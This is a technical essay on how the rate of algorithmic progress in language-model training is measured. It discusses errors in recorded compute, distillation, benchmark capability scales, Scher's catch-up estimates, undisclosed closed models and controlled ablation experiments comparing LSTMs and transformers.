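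If a fixed-target comparison uses two models released two years apart, each with a "likely" compute estimate, the annual factor is uncertain by about a factor of five in either direction. The errors are as likely to raise the result as to lower it, so they tend to cancel over many comparisons unless researchers select the models with the lowest recorded compute, but they do not cancel in a fitted statistical model.

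### Why random error makes progress look faster

Suppose performance, measured as the negative logarithm of loss, rises by b for each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose also that a year of better algorithms is worth g orders of magnitude (OOM) of compute. Then, apart from a constant,

performance = b × (log compute + g × years)

If recorded compute contains random errors, the models with the highest recorded compute for their date will tend to be ones whose compute researchers overestimated. Those with the lowest will tend to be underestimates. The real differences are therefore smaller than the recorded ones, and a tenfold difference in recorded compute appears to raise performance by only λb. The fraction λ is the real share of the variation in recorded compute around its trend over time:

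λ = real variance ÷ (real variance + error variance)

The errors largely average out within each year, so the fit still gets the total yearly improvement right. That total is b(g + δ), where δ is the yearly growth of compute in OOM. The fit attributes λbδ of it to compute and the remainder, b(g + δ(1 − λ)), to the passage of time. Dividing the year coefficient by the compute coefficient gives

measured rate = g/λ + δ(1 − λ)/λ

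If g is 0.48 OOM a year (3×), δ is 0.6 (4×) and λ is 0.8, the first term is 0.60 and the second is 0.15, so the measured rate is 0.75 OOM a year. True progress of 3× a year is then measured as 5.6×, and the halving time appears to be 4.8 months instead of 7.5. The formula is the same as Whitfill's for selection, with λ in place of 1 + k.

Epoch's ratings give a rough idea of what λ could be. In the next table, the true rate is still 3× a year, and every model in a dataset is assumed to have the same rating. The standard deviation of real compute around its trend is 1 OOM in the wide sample and 0.5 OOM in the narrow sample. A sample might be that narrow if researchers kept only the largest models of each year. All the values are illustrative.

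| Rating of every model | λ, wide sample | Measured rate, wide sample | λ, narrow sample | Measured rate, narrow sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident (factor of 3) | 0.92 | 3.7× | 0.75 | 7.0× |
| Likely (factor of 10) | 0.73 | 7.6× | 0.40 | 120× |
| Speculative (factor of 31) | 0.55 | 23× | 0.23 | 11,000× |

Widening the range of compute or improving the records would reduce this bias, but adding more models of the same kind would not. The language dataset of Ho and colleagues is probably closer to the wide sample, since the middle 80% or so of its models with known compute span more than four orders of magnitude. If the errors in recorded compute are mostly within a factor of three, random error alone adds little to the measured rate. Researchers with two independent estimates of each model's compute could also remove the bias by using one as an instrument for the other.

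### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the recorded value is the true value plus an unrelated error. When a researcher calculates the recorded value from a guessed utilisation of 30%, the true value is instead scattered around the recorded one. Statisticians call this Berkson error, and it does not bias the fit as long as the scatter is unrelated to the date and the recorded compute, because models with ten times more recorded compute did use ten times more on average. Filling in chip speeds from yearly averages also causes no bias if the averages are right. The illustration of 5.6× therefore exaggerates the bias for any dataset in which guessed utilisation is the main source of error. It fits better where researchers misread a figure or rely on a rough second-hand report.

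Compute figures estimated from benchmark scores are a much more serious problem. Epoch AI fits a curve of score against compute for well-documented models, then uses it to estimate an undocumented model's compute from its score. The undocumented model will look about as efficient as the documented ones, whatever its real efficiency, so including it would hide algorithmic progress. Epoch labels these estimates and advises leaving them out of any analysis of how benchmark scores relate to compute.

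An error in recorded compute that changes over time biases the measured rate of progress. If true utilisation doubled over five years while researchers kept assuming 30%, recorded compute would grow 0.06 OOM a year too slowly, and progress of 3× a year would look like about 3.5×. Epoch AI found weak evidence, based on poor data, that utilisation has been rising, and judged the effect small enough to ignore in its analysis of training compute.

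Assuming one epoch for undocumented models could bias the estimated rate of algorithmic progress in either direction. Suppose the assumption understates compute tenfold for the oldest models and the error shrinks to nothing over ten years. Recorded compute would grow 0.1 OOM a year faster than actual compute, and algorithmic progress of 3× a year would look like 2.4×. But developers probably repeat small datasets more often than large ones, so real differences in compute would be smaller than recorded ones, which would make progress look too fast.

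Errors can also be shared across a laboratory's models, because a researcher who misjudges utilisation for one of them will probably misjudge it for the rest. The shared error cancels in a comparison within one family, such as the Llama models. In a fit across laboratories, it makes that laboratory look more or less efficient than it is, and if most of the laboratory's models are recent, the error acts like drift. A bootstrap that resamples models one at a time treats the shared error as many independent ones, so its interval is too narrow.

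### Compute that the records leave out

Even an accurate record covers only some of the compute used to produce a model. For a distilled model, researchers usually count the compute used to train the small "student" but not its larger "teacher". Anson Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI that the resulting reduction in recorded compute is then counted as algorithmic progress.

Ho's example is DistilBERT, a smaller copy of Google's language model BERT. According to an article he co-wrote, it kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, which Ho describes as a 30- to 40-fold reduction.

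The 3% figure for DistilBERT's training compute relative to BERT's is doubtful. *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (Sanh et al., 2019) reports training on eight V100 chips for about 90 hours, or 720 chip-hours. It compares this only with RoBERTa, a different model based on BERT, which took 1,024 V100s for a day, or 24,576 chip-hours. DistilBERT used about 2.9% of that, so the 3% is probably a share of RoBERTa's compute. The paper gives no total for BERT itself.

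DistilBERT also performs worse than BERT, scoring 77.0 to BERT's 79.5 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Training BERT only until it reached 77.0 would have taken less compute than training it fully, so the saving at equal performance is smaller. DistilBERT's training also started from half of BERT's trained layers. When Sanh and colleagues started from random values instead, its score fell by 3.7 points, more than the 2.5-point gap between the two models.

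Counting the teacher's training compute eliminates the saving. If the student really took 3% of the teacher's compute, the two together took 103%. If ten students split the teacher's compute equally, each would account for 13%, and the saving would be about 8× instead of 33×.

Larger experiments support this accounting. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. They found that distillation beats ordinary training only if a teacher already exists or has other uses. Even then, ordinary training does at least as well once the student has enough data or compute, and the amount of compute needed grows with the student's size.

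Whether to count the teacher model's training compute depends on the purpose of the estimate. A developer who already has a teacher saves compute by distilling it. But someone had to train that teacher, so the student's compute understates what it would take to reach the same capability from scratch. Ho and colleagues avoided this problem in 2024 by excluding distilled models. That is harder to do for recent models, because developers may not disclose distillation. Ho thinks there is some chance that even OpenAI's o3 was partly distilled from GPT-4.5.

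Synthetic data, meaning training text generated by another model, raises the same problem. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter of the generating model, while training on a token takes about six per parameter of the model being trained. If a model with 100 billion parameters generates a trillion tokens and a model with 3 billion parameters trains on them once, generation takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP and training takes 1.8 × 10^22. The usual record would include only the training compute, which is less than a tenth of the total even without counting the larger model's own training.

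Recorded training compute also omits failed runs and experiments. Epoch AI recommends leaving out the trial versions that researchers train before they settle on a design, partly because developers seldom report them and partly because someone reproducing the model needs only the final design. This is sensible for measuring the compute needed to reproduce a model, but it excludes much of the compute used to develop it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) estimates the cost of hardware, energy and research staff for experiments as well as final training runs.

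These omissions would not bias a trend if the missing compute were always the same multiple of the recorded compute. If the missing compute grew over five years from nothing to the same size as the recorded compute, true progress of 3× a year would look like about 3.5×. If it grew to nine times the recorded compute, progress would look like about 4.8×. Teacher models and synthetic data have probably become more important in recent years, which would make measured progress faster than true progress. They cannot explain all of the measured progress, though, because some studies that try to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still find very high rates, as Ho notes.

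## Estimates from recent models, with closed frontier models missing

The data in Ho and colleagues' 2024 study end in 2023, when developers had not yet begun training models to reason at length before answering. Two analyses from December 2025 cover the later period. Both take training compute from Epoch AI's database and so leave out most closed models, which developers offer as a service without publishing the parameters.

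### Putting models on one scale

In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho and colleagues built their capability scale by fitting one formula to 1,324 benchmark scores from 179 models:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, and a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Two models with no benchmark in common still get comparable values of C if other models link the benchmarks they took. The formula includes neither compute nor release date, so it does not assume a trend.

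The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues fixed D at 0 and α at 1 for WinoGrande, a test of common sense. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its highest reasoning setting, has 2.65. These values predict WinoGrande scores of 83% and 93%.

Developers may train for particular tests, so Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that leading laboratories report with benchmarks they do not. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks. The difference could easily be due to chance, but it is as large as the gain from about a doubling of compute.

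### From capability to a yearly saving

The next step relates capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b

The slope k is the capability gained from a given proportional increase in compute, and b is the quality of a model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers need e^(Δb/k) times less compute for the same capability.

The three Llama families gave an average k of 0.168, so ten times more compute adds about 0.39 units. Ho and colleagues then calculated b for each model. Among undistilled models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, and e^(0.297/0.168) is about 6. The result depends heavily on the family:

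| Family used for k | k | Yearly rise in b | Annual factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2×–10×) |
| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1×–10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7×–50×) |

A low k raises the estimate both by attributing more of the observed improvement to algorithms and by converting each unit of that improvement into more compute.

The intervals in the table are too narrow because the calculation treats each family's k as exact, although it comes from only four models. We can tell because dividing the ends of each interval for the yearly rise in b by the family's k gives roughly the published ranges. The overall range of 1× to 50× runs from the lowest end of any interval to the highest, so it is not a 95% interval.

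Other choices mattered less. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date instead of the most capable ones, they got 9× a year, with a range of 3× to 40×. When they included distilled models, which added Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family to the estimate of k, they got about 5× a year.

### Regression and direct comparison

Ho and colleagues used ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a straight-line relationship, to predict capability from log compute and release date. This method does not need model families, and it gave an estimate of about 20× progress a year, with a 95% interval of 7× to 40×.

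The regression gives a yearly gain of 0.37 units at fixed compute. Combined with the estimate of 20× a year, this implies a k of about 0.12, well below the family average of 0.168. Developers with large compute budgets for their time may have tended to have worse algorithms, the negative correlation that Whitfill described. Random errors in recorded compute would also flatten the slope, and errors of the size that Epoch AI rates as "likely" could account for the whole difference. Under either explanation, 20× is too high. It could be right if Llama 3.1, whose k is also 0.12, is more typical of recent models than the older families are.

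For the direct comparison, Ho and colleagues fitted a line to the record-low compute in each of ten capability bands, each 0.3 units wide. The annual factors were 2×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, 10×, 20×, 40×, 300× and 400×, with a median of 10×.

The bands overlap, so the ten measurements are not independent. The bands are also wide. With k at 0.168, going from the bottom of a band to the top takes six times as much compute, which equals a year of progress by the main estimate. Shifting a band slightly can therefore change the result a lot. The band from 1.2 to 1.5 gives 400× a year, and the band from 1.4 to 1.7 gives 10×.

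Estimates from closed models released close together can be badly misleading. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and by outside estimates used a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million, in a year. If the releases had been two months apart, the same reduction would imply a factor of 15,625 a year. Ho and colleagues give this example as a warning, since two laboratories with different budgets and methods would produce such a gap even if neither had improved.

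### Scher's record-low lines

Aaron Scher mainly used direct comparison in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. He measured capability with the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index was an average of ten benchmarks at the time.

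Scher set a threshold at every fifth point of the index. For each threshold, he found the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model that did so, and fitted a line to the logarithm of their compute. He used only compute estimates that Epoch AI rated "confident" or "likely". As a check, he removed one record-setting model at a time, recalculated the records and refitted the line. The last column shows the lowest and highest rates from this check.

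| Index level | Record models | Period | Annual factor | With one model removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | Mar 2023–Aug 2025 | 16× | 9×–22× |
| 10 | 3 | Mar 2023–Apr 2024 | 70× | 1.2×–10,000,000× |
| 15 | 6 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 11× | 8×–13× |
| 20 | 8 | Mar 2023–Jul 2025 | 9× | 8×–33× |
| 25 | 7 | Jul 2024–Jul 2025 | 210× | 50×–320× |
| 30 | 5 | Dec 2024–Sep 2025 | 17× | 14×–26× |
| 35 | 5 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 26× | 21×–9,500× |
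| 40 | 6 | Jan 2025–Sep 2025 | 17× | 9×–17,000× |
| 45 | 6 | Feb 2025–Sep 2025 | 30,000× | 3,300×–210,000× |
| 50 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 2× | — |
| 55 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 11× | — |
| 60 | 2 | Aug 2025–Sep 2025 | 6× | — |

The median of the twelve slopes is 16× a year. Scher also took a weighted mean of the logarithmic slopes, choosing the weights by judgement and setting them to zero for the top three levels. This gave 57×, which is rounded to "60×" in the title. He forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

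At level 45, the fitted line falls about 300-fold in under seven months, equivalent to 30,000× per year. Excluding that level lowers the weighted mean from 57× to 25× but barely changes the median, so the median is the better summary of these data.

The levels also share models, so one mistaken compute estimate can change the slope of several lines at once. GPT-4 is the first point at the four lowest levels, because earlier models that had passed some of them had no compute estimate or no index score. Epoch AI rates GPT-4's compute estimate as only "speculative". Models dated 10 September 2025 set the final record at every level from 30 to 50. Early versions of Scher's analysis gave about 200× a year, partly because the database had wrong figures for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B.

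Widening the sample to include every compute estimate did not help. It added Grok 4 to the data, and Scher's estimated rate at level 50 became 2.65 × 10^16 a year. Using only "confident" estimates gave a median of 13×.

### The argument over Scher's result

One commenter argued that Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 drove the result because their developers had made up for inefficient algorithms with huge amounts of compute, so later models could easily match them with less. When Scher reran the analysis without these two models, the weighted mean fell to 44× and the median stayed at 16×. The commenter withdrew the claim but replied that two models should not move the mean that much. The commenter also suggested measuring catch-up to Grok or Llama separately from catch-up to GPT, Claude or Gemini, which is still a good idea.

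The commenter also took the huge range of slopes as a sign that the method is unreliable. Scher agreed that nobody should trust the exact number, but said most of his slopes are well above the 3× a year he had previously believed. He added that he should have expected this, because the 3× figure covers only pre-training, while his benchmark scores also reflect gains from post-training.

A harder objection is that newer models partly replace training compute with compute used to run them. A reasoning model writes thousands of extra tokens before it answers, and a count of training compute leaves these out. In Scher's own example, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out seven and a half months after its Qwen2.5-72B and beat it with 11 times less training compute, equivalent to a 47-fold reduction in a year. But it wrote about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million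 for the older model. At the prices Scher considered most realistic, running the tests cost $38 with the newer model and $3.40 with the older one.

However, the newer model uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for each token. Assuming two operations per active parameter per token, it completed the tests with about a third as many operations as the older model. So extra running compute does not explain the saving in training compute for this pair, although users paid more for the newer model.

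Scher thinks running costs matter little for catastrophic misuse, and cites a finding that AI models could develop a working cyberattack for about $24. The commenter replied that these costs matter for the work people currently pay to have AI do. Both can be right, because needing less training compute makes a capable model easier to build even if each use costs more.

Scher and the commenter disagreed more about the method than about the future. Scher used DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as his reference, an open model that scored 65.9 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. He predicted that by 29 September 2026 some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a 20-fold reduction. The commenter predicted 3 × 10^23 FLOP, a 13-fold reduction, but expected the index to overstate real catch-up. The predictions will be hard to settle because Scher expected the makeup of the index to change, and a score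 of 65 on a revised index may not represent the same capability.

### What developers do not disclose

Training compute is also poorly documented for the newest closed models. The latest ten summaries in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which run to 18 November 2026, include capability scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no training compute for any of the three. In *Frontier training compute*, the writer Dror Poleg charts the largest estimates in Epoch AI's database up to August 2026 and cautions that those for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may be revised.

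Other databases do not solve the problem. For large closed models, Mertens and colleagues could find parameter and token counts only on the website LifeArchitect.ai, whose figures are estimates. They added 16 models from this source, then repeated their analysis without them. The main patterns held, but this does not test whether the estimates for large closed models were right, because the repeat analysis left most of those models out. According to *GPT 6*, the website's page on GPT-6 Astra, that model's parameter and token counts are available only to institutional clients.

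Public data on post-training compute are even sparser, and Anson Ho, in an essay for Epoch AI, considers them too sparse to establish a trend. Ho lists a roughly tenfold efficiency gain from early reasoning models on GPQA and MATH, two sets of difficult science and mathematics questions, but a single gain is not enough to estimate a yearly rate.

Scher's compute figures mostly cover pre-training alone. He believes that post-training added less than 10% to the compute of the vast majority of his models, with Grok 4 as an exception. If he is right, the omission hardly affects his estimates. If unrecorded post-training compute grew over two years from nothing to the same size as pre-training compute, the estimated annual factor would be 1.4 times too high.

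### Which way the missing models bias the estimates

If closed laboratories' algorithms are better than open ones by a constant factor, leaving out closed models does not change the measured rate of progress. The capability gap is not enormous. Epoch AI estimates that the best open model's cyber skills are six to seven months behind the closed frontier, though differences in compute as well as algorithms could explain that lag.

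Growing secrecy would make progress look slower than it is. OpenAI published the size and training data of GPT-3 but not of GPT-4. If closed laboratories are three times as efficient as open ones, and a sample shifts over two years from closed models to open ones, progress of 6× a year will look like 3.5×. This bias affects any method that tracks algorithmic quality over time, including the main method of the 2025 benchmark study.

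Record-low lines can err in the other direction. Suppose a closed model first reaches some level in January with 10^25 FLOP, but its compute is secret. In April, an inefficient model with published compute reaches the same level with 4 × 10^25 FLOP. By the next January, the best open model needs 2 × 10^24 FLOP, and a closed model with secret compute needs 10^24. The true record falls tenfold in a year, while the published record falls 20-fold in nine months, or 54× a year. If only the final closed model's compute were secret, the published record would fall only fivefold in the year, which is too slow.

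Scher gave a real example like the April model. OpenAI's o1 came out before Grok 3, reached the same tier and plausibly used less compute, but there was no good compute estimate for o1, so Grok 3 became the first point at level 45. The 30,000× figure is therefore probably too high, even if the six compute estimates behind it are accurate. The commenter expected missing closed models to bias such analyses downwards overall. A downward bias seems more likely for the long lines at low levels, where an error in the first point is spread over more than two years.

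Small models are missing too. Epoch AI notes that models with less compute are less likely to meet its criteria for notable models or to have public documentation. Record lows in compute depend on such models, so their absence makes compute appear to fall more slowly than it does.

The premise that closed laboratories have better algorithms also lacks good evidence. The regression by Mertens and colleagues implies that OpenAI was about 10 times as efficient as small developers, Anthropic 9 times and xAI 13 times. Among developers of open models, the figures are 5 for Meta, 7 for Alibaba's Qwen group and around 60 for Microsoft and Nvidia. The 95% interval for OpenAI's figure runs from about 0.2 to 550, even if the effect of compute is treated as known exactly. These numbers compare the efficiency of the models each developer released, and small models that learned from larger ones can look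 extremely efficient.

### What can fill the gap

Open models are the best substitute for closed frontier models, because developers often publish the parameter and token counts and anyone can test the models. Researchers can use them to estimate how fast the compute needed for an existing capability falls, but not how good the algorithms inside closed laboratories are. Some of the progress in open models may also come from undisclosed distillation from closed models.

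Leaks and press reports are much rougher. If one end of a two-year comparison is off by a factor of 31, the most Epoch AI's "speculative" rating allows, then a measured rate of 6× a year could correspond to a true rate anywhere from about 1.1× to 33×.

Another option is to estimate a model's training compute from its developer's chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity of five leading developers and how they use it. However, it is hard to work out how much of a company's computing went into a particular model. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about 10% of it on the final training runs of released models. If one model's share could be from 3% to 30%, its compute is uncertain by a factor of ten even when the total is known exactly.

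Growing chip totals do not guarantee larger training runs. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although OpenAI had increased training compute about 100-fold with each full generation of GPT. Chip totals are most useful as an upper limit on training compute, since no training run can use more compute than its developer had.

### A check with one pair of models

Hardware records give much better compute estimates when a developer reports the chip time for a particular model. Training OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b took roughly 210,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, which have a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 30% to 50% utilisation, that is 2.3 to 3.8 × 10^23 FLOP. GPT-3 used about the same amount five years earlier, 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP, based on its 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens.

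GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b used their training compute very differently. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters but uses only 3.6 billion for each token. With GPT-3's compute, a model that uses 3.6 billion parameters per token could train on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on.

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho estimates a rate of 2× to 5× a year for this pair. He uses the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among GPT models that do not reason at length to estimate how much compute the older approach would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b. The saving over the whole period is roughly 40-fold to 4,000-fold.

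One company made both models, so differences between laboratories don't affect the result. Other factors make progress in training look faster. The newer model reasons before answering, it may have learned from a larger model's output, and newer models generally have more practice with MMLU's format. The model's small size probably makes progress look slower. Developers keep a model this small so that it is cheap to run, but a larger model trained on fewer tokens would probably have made better use of the same training compute.

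The pair covers five years, so progress could have been slow at first and faster later. If the rate was 3× a year until mid-2023 and then Scher's median of 16× for two years, the average would be 5.7× a year, just above Ho's range. With Scher's weighted mean of 60× for those two years, the average would be 9.5×, almost twice the top of the range. One pair of models can't rule out the weighted mean, but it is more consistent with the median.

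## Controlled experiments and dependence on compute scale

Controlled experiments avoid most of the problems with observational data, because researchers know exactly how much compute they used and can set budgets before seeing which design does better. Cost has kept these experiments small. The most detailed are in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Hans Gundlach and colleagues released in 2025 and have since revised. Their final runs took three days on eight V100 chips. They conclude that the most important innovations save more compute at larger scales, so a rate of progress measured with large models does not apply to small ones.

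### Removing one component at a time

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an older alternative. For each version, they tried several learning rates and measured the compute needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest that every version could reach. That loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 200, far worse than that of any model in use.

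| Newer component | Older alternative | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising values before each layer | Normalising them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW optimiser | Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| RMSNorm, a simpler normalisation | LayerNorm | 1.09× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Under 1.05× |

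Multiplying these gains exaggerates their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues also built a "Retro Transformer" with an older activation function, normalisation, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains gives the modern transformer a predicted efficiency gain of 3.55× over the Retro Transformer, but the measured gain was 1.33×. Over an LSTM, the predicted gain was 21.7× and the measured gain 7.9×. They attribute the difference to how well components suit one another. An old component may work worse in a modern design than in its original one, which makes its replacement look more valuable than it was.

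Mixing two kinds of measurement may explain much of this shortfall. The 1.33× and 7.9× come from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while the separate gains appear to come from individual runs. According to a footnote, individual runs would give 2.7× and 5.9× instead, which implies a 2.2× gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer. Multiplying that by 3.55 gives a predicted total of 7.8×, compared with the 5.9× measured, so interactions would reduce the total by a quarter instead of nearly two-thirds.

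In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) found even weaker interactions. They trained small copies of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each, and counted how many steps each variant needed to match the unmodified model's final loss. If a variant never reached that loss, they compared the two models at the variant's best loss.

| Change | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
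|---|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | 1.84× | 1.42× |
| Rotary encoding | 1.87× | 1.35× |
| FlashAttention (faster chip code for attention) | 1.06× | 1.00× |
| All three together | 3.48× | 1.80× |
| Multi-query attention (saves memory) | 0.67× | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention (skips some earlier tokens) | 0.52× | 0.96× |

Multiplying the top three rows gives 3.65× for the smaller model and 1.92× for the larger, only about 5% above the measured combinations.

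Sanderson and colleagues call the top three changes "compute-independent" because they help at every scale, and the two attention variants "compute-dependent" because they help only at larger scales. These labels fit the table only loosely, since the combined gain from the compute-independent changes halved when the model doubled in size. The optimiser speedups that Wen and colleagues measured also shrank as models grew.

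The bottom two rows also seem to contain an error. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a loss of 3.418 and multi-query attention 3.535, while the unmodified model got no lower than 3.542. A variant that beats the baseline's final loss in the same number of steps should have a gain above 1×, but the reported gains are 0.96× and 0.93×. If the losses are right, sparse attention helped the larger model considerably. The runs were also short (full training takes about 600,000 steps), so they mostly measure early learning.

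### LSTMs against transformers

To test whether gains grow with scale, Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and single-layer LSTMs with about 1.6 to 20.5 million. They trained every model on the same web text, using 40 tokens per parameter.

They tuned the learning rate separately for each design. At 11 model sizes, they tried eight learning rates in short runs, using 5% of the compute-optimal amount of data, and fitted a parabola to the results to estimate the best rate. They then fitted a power law to these estimates and used it to set the rate for every size. They also left out random dropout and a second layer, both of which would have handicapped the LSTM. Dropout raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

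Gundlach and colleagues subtracted an irreducible loss of 1.9 before comparing the designs. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to bring the remaining loss down to 3.4, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5. Extrapolating to 2017 compute levels gives a gap of about 77×. By contrast, the modern and Retro transformers improved with compute at almost the same rate, and so did transformers trained with AdamW and SGD.

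The 77× figure is higher than other estimates for the same transition. Sanderson and colleagues get 20× to 50× from the translation results in the original transformer paper. The basic transformer used 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP, about 23 times less than a rival that used 7.7 × 10^19 and did no better. The upper end comes from comparing the larger transformer with an ensemble of several networks, so it probably overstates the saving over a single network. Gundlach and colleagues also cite 60× from Ho and colleagues, although the median estimate quoted earlier from that 2024 study was 7.2×.

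*Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (Droppo and Elibol, 2021) showed that speech models follow scaling laws over a hundredfold range of model and dataset sizes. Gundlach and colleagues cite it for its finding that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs, and Sanderson and colleagues cite it for its finding that LSTMs do better at small scale. These findings are compatible, because an architecture that improves faster with scale can start behind and overtake. But Gundlach and colleagues also cite two studies, from 2017 and 2022, that found little change in scaling exponents between architectures.

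### Why the gain depends on compute

Let p be the transformer's scaling exponent for compute and q the LSTM's. The fitted curves are

transformer: L − E = a/C^p, with a = 86.2 and p = 0.093

LSTM: L − E = b/C^q, with b = 39.7 and q = 0.067

where L is the loss, E the irreducible loss and C the training compute. Suppose a transformer trained with C has the same loss as an LSTM trained with G × C. Setting the two losses equal and solving for G gives the compute-equivalent gain:

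G = (b/a)^(1/q) × C^(p/q − 1)

If p and q were equal, G would be the same at every compute scale. Here p/q − 1 is about 0.39, so ten times more compute multiplies the gain by 10^0.39, or about 2.4. The transformer needs about 27 times more compute for the harder loss target than for the easier one, so the formula gives a factor of 27^0.39, or about 3.6. This is close to the measured rise from 7.9× to 29×, a factor of about 3.7.

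A gain can also depend on scale when only the split between parameters and data changes. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022, with a model called Chinchilla, that model and dataset should grow at about the same rate. With their fitted values, the scaling law for N parameters and D tokens is

L = 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28 + 1.69

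The best split under this law increases N as C^0.45 and D as C^0.55, so both error terms fall as C^−0.15. Kaplan's advice is to increase N as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, which makes the data term fall as C^−0.076, half as fast. At large scale the shortage of data dominates the loss, and a developer who follows Kaplan falls further behind the best split as compute grows.

In the exact formula that Gundlach and colleagues derive from this, the compute saved by switching to the better split first falls with scale and then rises. The saving is 2.6× at 10^16 FLOP, almost nothing at 10^19, where the two recipes nearly coincide, 3.4× at 10^22, and 18× at 10^24. These numbers assume that developers followed Kaplan's advice before 2022, which Gundlach and colleagues say is unclear for many models.

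### Reconstructing eleven years of progress

From these results, Gundlach and colleagues estimate how much more compute an LSTM would need to match a 2023 model trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. They include a 2× gain from the literature for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token. Because gains multiply, they use the logarithm of each gain to calculate its share of the total.

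| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of log gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with Kaplan's split | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else, including mixture of experts | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain, which is equivalent to 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain would be only about 20× (1.3× a year), less than the 32× that Gundlach and colleagues expect from hardware over a decade.

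Gundlach and colleagues find a 6.5× gap between their total efficiency gain of 3,360× and the 22,000× that Ho and colleagues extrapolate, but the two totals cover different periods. At the 2.83× a year that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues' 2024 study, compute requirements fall 22,000-fold in about nine and a half years. Over the eleven years that the 3,360× covers, they would fall about 93,000-fold, and the gap would be 28×. Better data (up to 3×) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.68×) could explain about 5× of this gap. Gundlach and colleagues left both out of their total because the estimates are too uncertain.

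The estimates conflict less than they seem to. Progress of 2.1× a year means the compute needed halves every 11 months, which is well within Ho and colleagues' pooled interval of about 2 to 22 months.

The 88% share depends on which innovations are on the list. Adding the estimates for data and tokenisation would lower it to 74%. The 2× allowance for mixture of experts is also disputable. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7× to 11×, although the 11× figure assumes that mixture of experts accounts for DeepSeek-V3's entire advantage over a Llama model. Replacing 2× with 7× in the reconstruction would raise the total to nearly 12,000×.

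### Exponential progress or none, depending on the baseline

If gains depend on compute, a laboratory can appear to make steady algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose it adopts a mixture-of-experts transformer in year 1 and keeps the same design, but increases its training compute tenfold each year. The design always needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer to reach the same performance, but its advantage over an LSTM doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. Compared with an LSTM, the laboratory's algorithms therefore appear to become twice as efficient each year.

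| Year | Compute used | Compute an LSTM would need | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^18 | 2 × 10^19 | 20× | 2× |
| 2 | 10^19 | 4 × 10^20 | 40× | 2× |
| 3 | 10^20 | 8 × 10^21 | 80× | 2× |
| 4 | 10^21 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 160× | 2× |

Progress is 2× a year when measured against the LSTM and zero when measured against the ordinary transformer. Both measurements are correct. In year 4, a developer who still used LSTMs would need 160 times more compute. But the doubling from year 3 to year 4 came from growth in compute rather than that year's research, so it would not continue if compute stopped growing.

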